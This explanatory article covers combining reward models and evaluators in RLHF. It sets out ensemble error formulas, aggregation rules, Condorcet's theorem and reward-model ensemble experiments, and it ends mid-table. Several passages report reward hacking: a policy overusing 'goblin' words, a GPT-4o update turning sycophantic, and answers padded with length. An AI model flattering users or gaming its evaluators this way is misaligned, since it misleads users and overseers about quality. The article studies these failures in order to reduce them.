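# Combining several reward models or value frameworks: which errors it removes and which remain

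## What evaluators do in training, and three reasons to use more than one

AI developers cannot write down in full what makes an answer good, so they train and test their systems against evaluators. An evaluator is anything that scores or ranks a system's outputs: a trained scoring model, a second AI system acting as judge, a written list of criteria, a person or a moral theory. Each is meant to measure a target quality, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, but gives some outputs the wrong score. A common remedy is to combine the scores of several evaluators. This reduces the errors peculiar to one evaluator but not the errors they all share, and training tends to push a system towards the outputs that its evaluators overrate.

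A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of answering questions. Evaluators are used in the next stage, post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then score the model's own answers and use the scores to adjust it. The model being adjusted is called the policy. When the scores are based on human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

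### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard evaluator in RLHF is the reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They ask for comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The developers then add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for any prompt and response, and train it to score the preferred response in each pair higher.

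The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.82 of being chosen. The training loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is about 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and the next update narrows the gap between the scores. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to predict which responses people will pick, including for prompts nobody has labelled.

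Only differences between scores matter here, as Lambert (2025) points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 still give a probability of 0.82. This becomes a problem with more than one reward model, because each can have its own arbitrary zero for every prompt, which makes the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

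A language-model judge is a cheaper kind of evaluator. Developers give an existing language model instructions, a question and one or more answers to judge. One well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers. He estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces noise but not bias.

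A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, that a judge applies item by item. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric combines hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) with looser principles such as clear organisation and engaging language. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

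### What training does with the score

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which requires no further training. A developer draws n responses from a model and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. This shifts the answers that reach users towards whatever the evaluator rates well, and the shift grows with n.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most developers also include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the model it started from. The quantity to maximise is then

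$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model. It is zero when nothing has changed. Developers choose $\lambda$, the price of moving away.

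If training reached the exact optimum of this expression, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$. Halpern and colleagues use this standard result to show how small mistakes in a score can grow. If two responses are equally good but one has a score half a point too high, the odds in favour of the overrated response rise by a factor of about 1.6 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 148 when $\lambda = 0.1$. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage, but it also limits the improvement, and it does not identify which scores are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise note that the penalty can limit the exploitation of errors without addressing the errors themselves.

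This exploitation is called reward hacking. A policy hacks its reward when its score rises through evaluator error and target quality does not rise. One stricter definition requires quality to fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course. Early in training, score and quality improve together. Later, optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

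OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of reward hacking in unusual detail, though it does not use that term. After OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward signal for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could select. The signal was meant to encourage a playful style, but it also gave higher scores to responses with creature words, so training made the model use them more. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than outputs for the same problems without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion even though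 the reward did not apply.

### Three reasons to use more than one evaluator

A second evaluator without a bias toward goblins would have helped in that case. But "use several evaluators" can mean three quite different things, and people often confuse them.

The simplest reason to use several evaluators is to get several estimates of the same quality. A developer might fit five reward models to the same set of comparisons, varying only the random starting point, or ask three judges which of two summaries is more faithful to its source. Such a group is called an ensemble, and the function that combines its scores into one, such as the mean or the minimum, is called the aggregation rule. Error here means the gap between a score and the target quality. Each estimate can be right or wrong, even if that is hard to check, so when two estimates differ, at least one is wrong.

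A developer may also want separate measures of different qualities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company considers when choosing reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published statement of intended behaviour, and whether users like them. Scores for these qualities should differ, since users may dislike a correct answer. Averaging a correctness score with a popularity score determines how much a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other, but doesn't cancel errors in either.

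Errors can then come from an inaccurate measure or, even when every measure is accurate, from the wrong weights. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 seems to be a case of wrong weights. It added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) in check. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The problem seems to have been how much the ratings counted, as OpenAI gave no indication that they misrepresented what users liked.

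The hardest case is when evaluators embody different views about what should count as good. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Many of the judgments that go into a reward model are more like the choice between poems, and some concern politics, religion or acceptable risk, where people have reasons for disagreeing. As Halpern and colleagues point out, standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth.

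A Bradley–Terry fit does not distinguish disagreement from carelessness. Suppose 100 people each compare two answers to a question about assisted dying, and 60 choose A. The fit puts A ahead by about 0.41, because $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. It would produce the same lead if all 100 people shared a standard that supports A but applied it so carelessly that they chose B four times in ten. The 40 votes for B would then be mistakes, whereas in a divided group they are a minority's considered opinion, and calling them errors takes a side. Written principles do not avoid this problem, since somebody has to choose them and settle conflicts between them.

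Whether there is a moral truth for evaluators to get wrong depends on one's view of ethics. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers can treat different moral theories as rival estimates of those answers, as the literature on moral uncertainty usually does. Someone who rejects that idea can still find more modest errors. A score meant to represent a group's view may misrepresent it, and an aggregation rule may not treat people as its designers promised. But on this view, measurement can't resolve the dispute between the 60 and the 40, so it has to be settled fairly.

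### Shared and member-specific error

Two kinds of error matter most for combining evaluators, and they are easiest to define when the evaluators all estimate the same quality. In the invented example below, three evaluators score four responses to the same question from 0 to 10, and the target quality of each response is known.

| Response | Target quality | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Mean score |
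|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct but incomplete | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Off topic | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long and empty | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Evaluator A rates the off-topic response six points too high, and the others rate it correctly. An error that only one evaluator makes is called member-specific error. Taking the mean of the three scores cuts it to two points, which is enough to put the off-topic response back in last place. All three evaluators rate the long, empty response six points too high, so the mean is also six points too high. This is shared error, which all the evaluators make on the same outputs and in the same direction. Best-of-n with the mean score would return the long, empty response and discard the one that deserved an 8. Using the median or the minimum instead would remove A's error entirely, but the long, empty response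 would still score 9.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the distinction into symbols. Leaving aside constant offsets, the score from evaluator $j$ is

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is target quality, $c$ the shared error and $u_j$ the error specific to that evaluator. In the table, $c$ is 6 for the long, empty response and 0 elsewhere, while $u_A$ is 6 for the off-topic response. The offsets can be left aside because an evaluator that marks every response to a prompt two points too low does not change which response wins. Real errors are seldom this tidy. Three members out of five may share a mistake that the other two avoid, and averaging then removes part of it.

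Both rows have real examples. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that one reward model in an ensemble wrongly scored as good, an error that the other members could offset. They also show a wordy reply that failed to answer the question but that every member scored as good.

Length bias is a realistic example of the shared error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models' scores have correlated with response length, independently of content, since RLHF was first used on language models. This is partly because longer responses are overrepresented among those that annotators chose, so reward models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the language-model evaluators used in developing a reasoning model also favoured longer outputs over concise ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the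 reasoning.

Optimisation then increases the slant. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average response length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a set of test prompts. Rescaling the reward to account for length achieved comparable or better results with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra text was not needed for better answers.

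Measures of different qualities can share an error too, for example when length inflates both a helpfulness score and an accuracy score. They can also share a blind spot, which is a kind of output they systematically misjudge or a consideration they leave out. OpenAI's offline tests and user trials both gave favourable results before the April 2025 update, but neither was set up to track sycophancy. Conflicting views of what is good share a blind spot if they all omit the same consideration, such as the interests of people nobody consulted, though only someone who thinks those interests count will call the omission an error.

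## How averaging reduces error and which part it cannot reduce

In the invented example, averaging corrected the ranking of the off-topic response but not that of the long, empty one. In the many cases between these two, how much averaging helps depends on how strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated, and a short formula gives the amount. Statisticians and decision theorists used this formula for surveys and human experts long before reward models existed.

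### The variance of an average score

Suppose $J$ evaluators each score a large pool of possible responses to one prompt, with some error on each response. We first subtract each evaluator's average error, which we return to below, so that its remaining errors average zero and their variance is the average of their squares. Each evaluator's errors have the same variance, $s^2$, and $r$ is the correlation between two evaluators' errors, averaged over all pairs. Because the variances are equal, a correlation of 1 means that two evaluators make identical errors, and 0 means that their errors don't rise and fall together.

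For two evaluators, the error of the mean score is $(e_1 + e_2)/2$, and its square is $(e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2e_1e_2)/4$. Over the pool of responses, $e_1^2$ and $e_2^2$ each average $s^2$, while $e_1e_2$ averages $rs^2$. The error variance of the mean score is therefore $s^2(1+r)/2$. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but removes only a fifth of it if $r$ is 0.6.

With $J$ evaluators the same expansion has $J$ squares and $J(J-1)$ products, so

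$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[J s^2 + J(J-1)\,r s^2\right] = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + r\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

As $J$ grows, the bracket falls towards $r$. If $r$ is positive, no number of evaluators can bring the variance below $rs^2$. Negative correlations would reduce the variance further, because the errors would tend to offset each other, but the average correlation in a large ensemble can't be far below zero. Afrin and Shihab note that it can never be lower than $-1/(J-1)$, which is about −0.11 for ten evaluators.

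### How many independent evaluators an ensemble is worth

If their errors were independent, $n$ evaluators would bring the variance down to $s^2/n$. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of evaluators:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,r}.$$

Averaging ten evaluators whose errors have a correlation of $r = 0.3$ reduces error only as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones. As the ensemble grows, this effective number rises toward a limit of $1/r$, which is 3.3 when $r$ is 0.3 and 2 when $r$ is 0.5.

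*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that matching $n_0$ independent judgments takes $n_0(1-r)/(1-n_0r)$ correlated ones. When $r$ is 0.3, it takes four evaluators to match two independent ones and 21 to match three, and no number can match four.

The idea of an equivalent number of independent experts goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate it and collect correlations between human experts from earlier studies: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But if those figures describe the experts' opinions rather than their errors, they can't be used directly in the formula, because two faultless forecasters would agree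 perfectly and have no errors to correlate. Measuring $r$ requires knowing the target quality on at least a sample. For language-model judges, such measurements have put the effective number near two, both for nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and for 32 in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

### Splitting the error into a shared part and an own part

The ceiling is easier to understand if each error is split, as before, into a shared part $c$ and an own part $u_j$. The mean of the errors is then $c$ plus the mean of the $u_j$. Averaging $c$ with itself returns $c$. If the own parts are unrelated to $c$ and to each other, and all have the same variance,

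$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Averaging divides only the variance that evaluators don't share by $J$. This is equivalent to the earlier formula, with $r$ equal to the shared variance as a fraction of one evaluator's total variance.

Suppose the shared part has variance 0.3 and the own part 0.7, so that a single evaluator has variance 1 and $r$ is 0.3.

| Evaluators | Variance of the mean | Effective number | Shared part of what remains |
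|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.307 | 3.3 | 98% |
| No limit | 0.30 | 3.3 | 100% |

Adding a second evaluator removes 0.35 of the variance, while going from ten evaluators to a hundred removes only 0.063. The typical size of an error, which is the square root of the variance, falls from 1.00 to 0.61 with ten evaluators and can't go below 0.55 however many are added. As evaluators are added, shared error makes up more of the remaining variance, reaching four fifths with ten evaluators. This shared error is the part that a policy can still exploit when it searches for high scores.

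Errors are often shared by only some of the evaluators. For example, a family of evaluators built from the same base model may share mistakes that another family does not. Suppose each evaluator's error has variance 1, of which 0.1 is common to all evaluators, 0.4 is common to its family, and 0.5 is its own. Averaging ten evaluators from one family gives a variance of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55. Averaging five from each of two families gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35, because the two family errors partly cancel, even though the number and quality of the evaluators are the same.

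### Constant bias

So far the errors have varied from response to response around an average of zero. Suppose every evaluator also scores responses half a point too high on average. The mean score will also be half a point too high, however many evaluators there are. Average squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias, so in the example it rises by 0.25 in every case. It is now 1.25 for one evaluator and 0.62 for ten, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.55.

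The correlation $r$ does not reflect this bias, because it measures only how errors vary around their averages. A group of evaluators could have uncorrelated errors, and so an effective number that looks ideal, yet all be too generous. If their biases differ, the ensemble's bias is the average of theirs, so one evaluator that is half a point too generous can offset another that is half a point too strict.

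A constant offset does not affect which response to a prompt scores highest, but it matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe enough to show a user. A shared bias towards one type of response, such as long answers, does more damage because it changes the ranking.

### Disagreement and the average member

The variance formula needs assumptions about a whole pool of responses. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an identity that holds for every single response, however the errors are related. Write each evaluator's error as the ensemble's error plus a deviation from it, $e_j = \bar e + (e_j - \bar e)$. Squaring this gives

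$$e_j^2 = \bar e^2 + (e_j - \bar e)^2 + 2\bar e\,(e_j - \bar e).$$

Now average over the evaluators. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears, and rearranging leaves

$$\bar e^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. In the invented example, the members' errors on the off-topic response were 6, 0 and 0. Their average squared error is 12 and their disagreement is 8, so the ensemble's squared error is 4, the square of its two-point error. On the long, empty response, the errors were 6, 6 and 6. The average squared error is 36 and the disagreement is zero, so the ensemble's squared error is also 36.

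The identity also accounts for the figures in the table. With ten evaluators, the members' average squared error is 1.00, and the expected disagreement is nine tenths of each evaluator's own variance, or 0.63. Subtracting the disagreement leaves 0.37, the expected squared error of the averaged score.

Disagreement is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. This holds even if the members are not independent or competent, which is a good reason to average when nobody knows which evaluator is best. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the identity to explain gains from averaging the probability forecasts of several AI models. But the ensemble can still have a larger error than its best member. On the off-topic response, a developer who already knew that evaluator B was reliable would have done better to use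 B alone.

Making evaluators disagree more reduces the combined error only if the added disagreement outweighs any increase in their individual errors. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", on the condition that the individual errors should not grow. In one experiment they trained five small neural networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each network to make the five differ more. The ensemble did about as well as when every network saw all 200 examples. In other set-ups, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because it makes the networks disagree more but also makes each of them less accurate.

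A developer can compute the disagreement term from the scores alone, because the target quality cancels out of it. The members' average squared error is at least as large as this term, but it can also be large when the members agree, as in the example of the long, empty response.

### When a noisier evaluator is worth adding

Suppose a developer has one good evaluator and is thinking of averaging in a worse one. Let their errors have standard deviations (square roots of the variances) $s_1$ and $s_2$, with $s_1$ the smaller, and correlation $r$. With unequal variances the earlier expansion gives

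$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2r s_1 s_2}{4}.$$

The average beats the better evaluator when this is less than $s_1^2$, which means

$$s_2^2 + 2r s_1 s_2 < 3 s_1^2.$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging in a second evaluator can improve the result even when its variance is up to three times that of the better one. The limit falls to about 2.1 times at a correlation of 0.3 and about 1.4 times at 0.7. When the correlation is 1, a noisier evaluator never helps.

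Equal weights are a crude choice when one evaluator is known to be worse. The best weights give the noisier evaluator a positive share whenever the error correlation $r$ is less than $s_1/s_2$, the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. If the noisier evaluator has twice the standard deviation of the better one and their errors are uncorrelated, equal weighting raises the variance from 1 to 1.25, but giving the noisier evaluator a weight of one fifth lowers it to 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, its best weight is zero. Krogh and Vedelsby also observe that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that it should get no weight.

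Choosing weights that minimise variance requires estimates of the variances and correlations, which in turn depend on knowing the target quality for some responses. Even then, as Afrin and Shihab point out, these weights do not deal with a bias that nobody has observed.

### Majority votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

Many evaluators return a verdict instead of a number, such as which of two answers is better or whether a claim is true. The usual way to combine verdicts is a majority vote, and the classic result about majority votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that there are two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

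If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such evaluators, the majority is right 92.2% of the time.

More voters help when each voter's chance of being right, $p$, is above one half. Adding two voters to a panel changes the verdict only if the current majority rests on a single vote and both new voters oppose it. The odds that such a change corrects a wrong verdict rather than overturning a right one are $p$ to $1-p$, or seven to three when $p = 0.7$. If $p$ is below one half, the change is more likely to overturn a right verdict, so a larger panel does worse.

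The assumption of equal competence matters because a majority vote can be less accurate than the best evaluator alone. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, even if their errors are independent. When errors are independent and the accuracies are known, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that evaluator's odds of being right. Here, the strongest evaluator's vote would always outweigh the other two combined.

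Independence is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still have correlated votes, because shared evidence, training or circumstances influence them all. Running each judge separately therefore prevents one from copying another but does not make their errors independent.

The theorem might still apply if votes are treated as independent once all their common causes are fixed, including the item itself, but each voter must then be more likely right than wrong on every kind of item. Some items are misleading, such as a fluent answer with a subtle error, which may fool almost any evaluator. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because fixing more common causes makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

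Suppose a share $q$ of items misleads every evaluator, and the theorem's assumptions hold on the others. As the panel grows, the majority remains wrong on the misleading items and becomes almost always right on the rest, so its accuracy approaches $1-q$. The table compares two panels in which each member is right 70% of the time. In one panel, the members' errors are independent. In the other, 10% of items mislead everyone, and on the remaining 90% each member is right about 78% of the time, independently of the others.

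| Panel size | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 10% of items mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

With three members each, the two panels have almost the same accuracy, but with 25, one is nearly perfect and the other has almost reached the highest accuracy it can. Large panels can fail even on items that their evaluators sometimes judge correctly. If each evaluator is right 40% of the time on an item, the majority of a large panel will almost always be wrong on it.

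A better rule than majority voting can recover some of these items, but not all. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no rule that returns one member's answer can be right more often than $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of items on which all members are wrong. This includes rules that choose which model to trust for each question. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derive a minimum error rate for combining true-or-false votes, however many there are. In their model, each voter has a hidden normally distributed variable, partly shared with the other voters, and errs when it falls below a threshold. If every voter is right 80% of the time, at least 6.2% of final verdicts are wrong when the hidden variables have a correlation of 0.3, and at least 12.8% are wrong when the correlation is 0.55.

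Chen proves that pairwise correlations alone do not determine $\beta$. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong on half of the items, with no correlation between any two. If all three are right on a quarter of the items and exactly two are wrong on the rest, $\beta$ is zero. If all three are wrong on a quarter and exactly one is wrong on the rest, $\beta$ is 25%. The majority is right on 25% of items in the first case and 75% in the second, although every accuracy and pairwise correlation is the same.

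Researchers often use the correlations between pairs of models to estimate how often all the models in a large group fail together. Turkmen and colleagues found that a statistical model of this kind fitted well for 12 language models answering true-or-false medical questions. Chen tested 67 models on open-ended competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but its lower end is still above the prediction.

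## Ensembles of reward models trained on the same preferences

The easiest ensemble to build is a set of reward models fitted to one collection of human comparisons. Its members can be expected to share errors, because they all learn from the same annotators and usually start from the same language model. Most experiments since 2022 have found that such an ensemble beats a single reward model. Results vary on how far it protects against reward hacking, and much of that variation comes from differences in how target quality was measured.

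### What varies between the members

Averaging identical reward models achieves nothing, so their training runs must differ in some way. The easiest thing to change is the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made five reward models this way. They trained each one on all the data, since models trained on less of it tend to be less accurate.

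Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, varied the data as well. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from about half the comparisons and any two members shared about a quarter of the full set.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, each with a different seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. This is much more expensive, because pretraining is the costliest part of making a language model. Other developers save money by sharing nearly all the weights across the ensemble. They attach several small output layers to one language model, or train several adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

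The scores then need a common zero. Suppose two members agree that answer A is one point better than answer B, but one scores them 5 and 4 and the other scores them 1 and 0. The mean still puts A one point ahead. But the minimum comes from the second member for both answers, so the first has no influence. The standard deviation is 2 for both answers, which suggests serious disagreement even though the members agree on how much better A is. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, describes centring the scores as crucial but often overlooked. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary contradicts its source, already have a fixed zero.

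### How each aggregation rule handles an error

In this invented example, five members with a common zero score four answers to the same question.

| Answer | Target quality | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, scored correctly | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good, one member underrates it | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
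| Poor, one member overrates it | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Poor, all members overrate it | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the mean, one large error is enough to put a poor answer (2.6) ahead of a good one (2), and Coste and colleagues object to it for this reason. The median withstands errors in one or two members out of five but fails when three share the error. The minimum is the most cautious rule, because it overrates an answer only if every member does. But it underrates a good answer if even one member does, as the second row shows.

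Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalises disagreement in either direction. If a share $p$ of the members overrates an answer by the same amount $d$ and the rest are right, the combined score is too high by $d\,(p - \sqrt{p(1-p)})$. This makes the score too low when fewer than half the members are wrong and too high when more than half are. With three members out of five wrong, about 11% of the error remains, compared with 60% under the mean and all of it under the median.

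Coste and colleagues subtracted the variance instead:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

Here $k$ is the number of members, $\bar r$ is their mean score, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty (not the KL coefficient). Variance grows with the square of the disagreement, so when only some members score a response too high, a large enough error adds more to the penalty than to the mean. If all the members make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so all of these rules return the inflated score.

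Weight averaging combines the reward models themselves instead of their scores. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one member. The members must start from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning then leaves their weights close enough that a weighted average of two members is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, so weight averaging cannot use the separately pretrained members that Eisenstein and colleagues built.

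A simplified model in the same paper suggests which errors weight averaging removes. Suppose each training run has probability $p$ of learning to use some feature of the text. In a large ensemble, averaging predictions gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, and averaging the models' weights gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. The square appears because averaging the weights dilutes the feature twice, in the part of the network that detects it and in the part that turns it into a score. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore counts for 0.2 under the first method and 0.04 under the second, which is useful when the quirk is noise. But a preference for long answers that every run learns from the comparisons counts for 1 under both.

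### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between ensemble members shows where a reward model is likely to be wrong. If it does, developers can save money by asking people to label only the pairs on which the members disagree most. They used several methods to select 4,096 comparisons from a training set of about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, each time taking the pair that the method ranked highest among 16 random ones. Selecting by disagreement produced no better reward models than selecting at random.

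Gleave and Irving then tested whether disagreement between members predicted the ensemble's error. To compute the error on every pair, they trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Ensembles had done better in simulated robotics and Atari games, and most earlier work on uncertainty had used networks trained from scratch. The experiment covered only summarisation and did not train a policy, so it did not show whether an ensemble would reduce reward hacking.

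Coste and colleagues studied that question the following year. Instead of human annotators, they used a reference reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training pairs, and later used its scores as the measure of true quality. The ensemble members were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement among human annotators.

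In best-of-n sampling with n as high as 12,500, ensembles improved final quality over the average member by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Quality never declined as n grew when the members' scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but it did decline when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, a harder test, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced the decline in quality but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's gains. Disagreement within the ensemble was also consistent with the policy exploiting individual members. With noisy labels, disagreement rose about 2.5 times during training on the mean but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

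Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a large language model. A policy trained on an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on a single one. But the same language model judged the comparisons, so any bias in its labels would have counted as quality. Scores from a separate, larger reward model followed the familiar pattern of rising and then collapsing during reinforcement learning. Averaging more models delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and going from six to ten did not raise the peak score.

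The paper gives less evidence on whether weight averaging beats ordinary score averaging. Weight averaging did better when each method had two members. The researchers did not try a larger ensemble of separate models because of the computing required, so the paper does not compare the two methods with six members each.

### Five pretrainings by five fine-tunings

Eisenstein and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, which none of the other experiments did. They used T5, a language model from Google, at three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). At each size they pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries factually consistent with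 the article.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The XL models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when their scores were used to select outputs. When one XL model selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave its selections an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those selections an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the fine-tuning seed changed, and about 24% when the pretraining changed. Even the 24% figure probably understates how much the gain was exaggerated, because all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons.

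The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble has its own. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, compared the chosen summaries with summaries from the starting model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the chosen summary won, with n = 64.

| Evaluator used to choose the summary | Base | Large | XL |
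|---|---|---|---|
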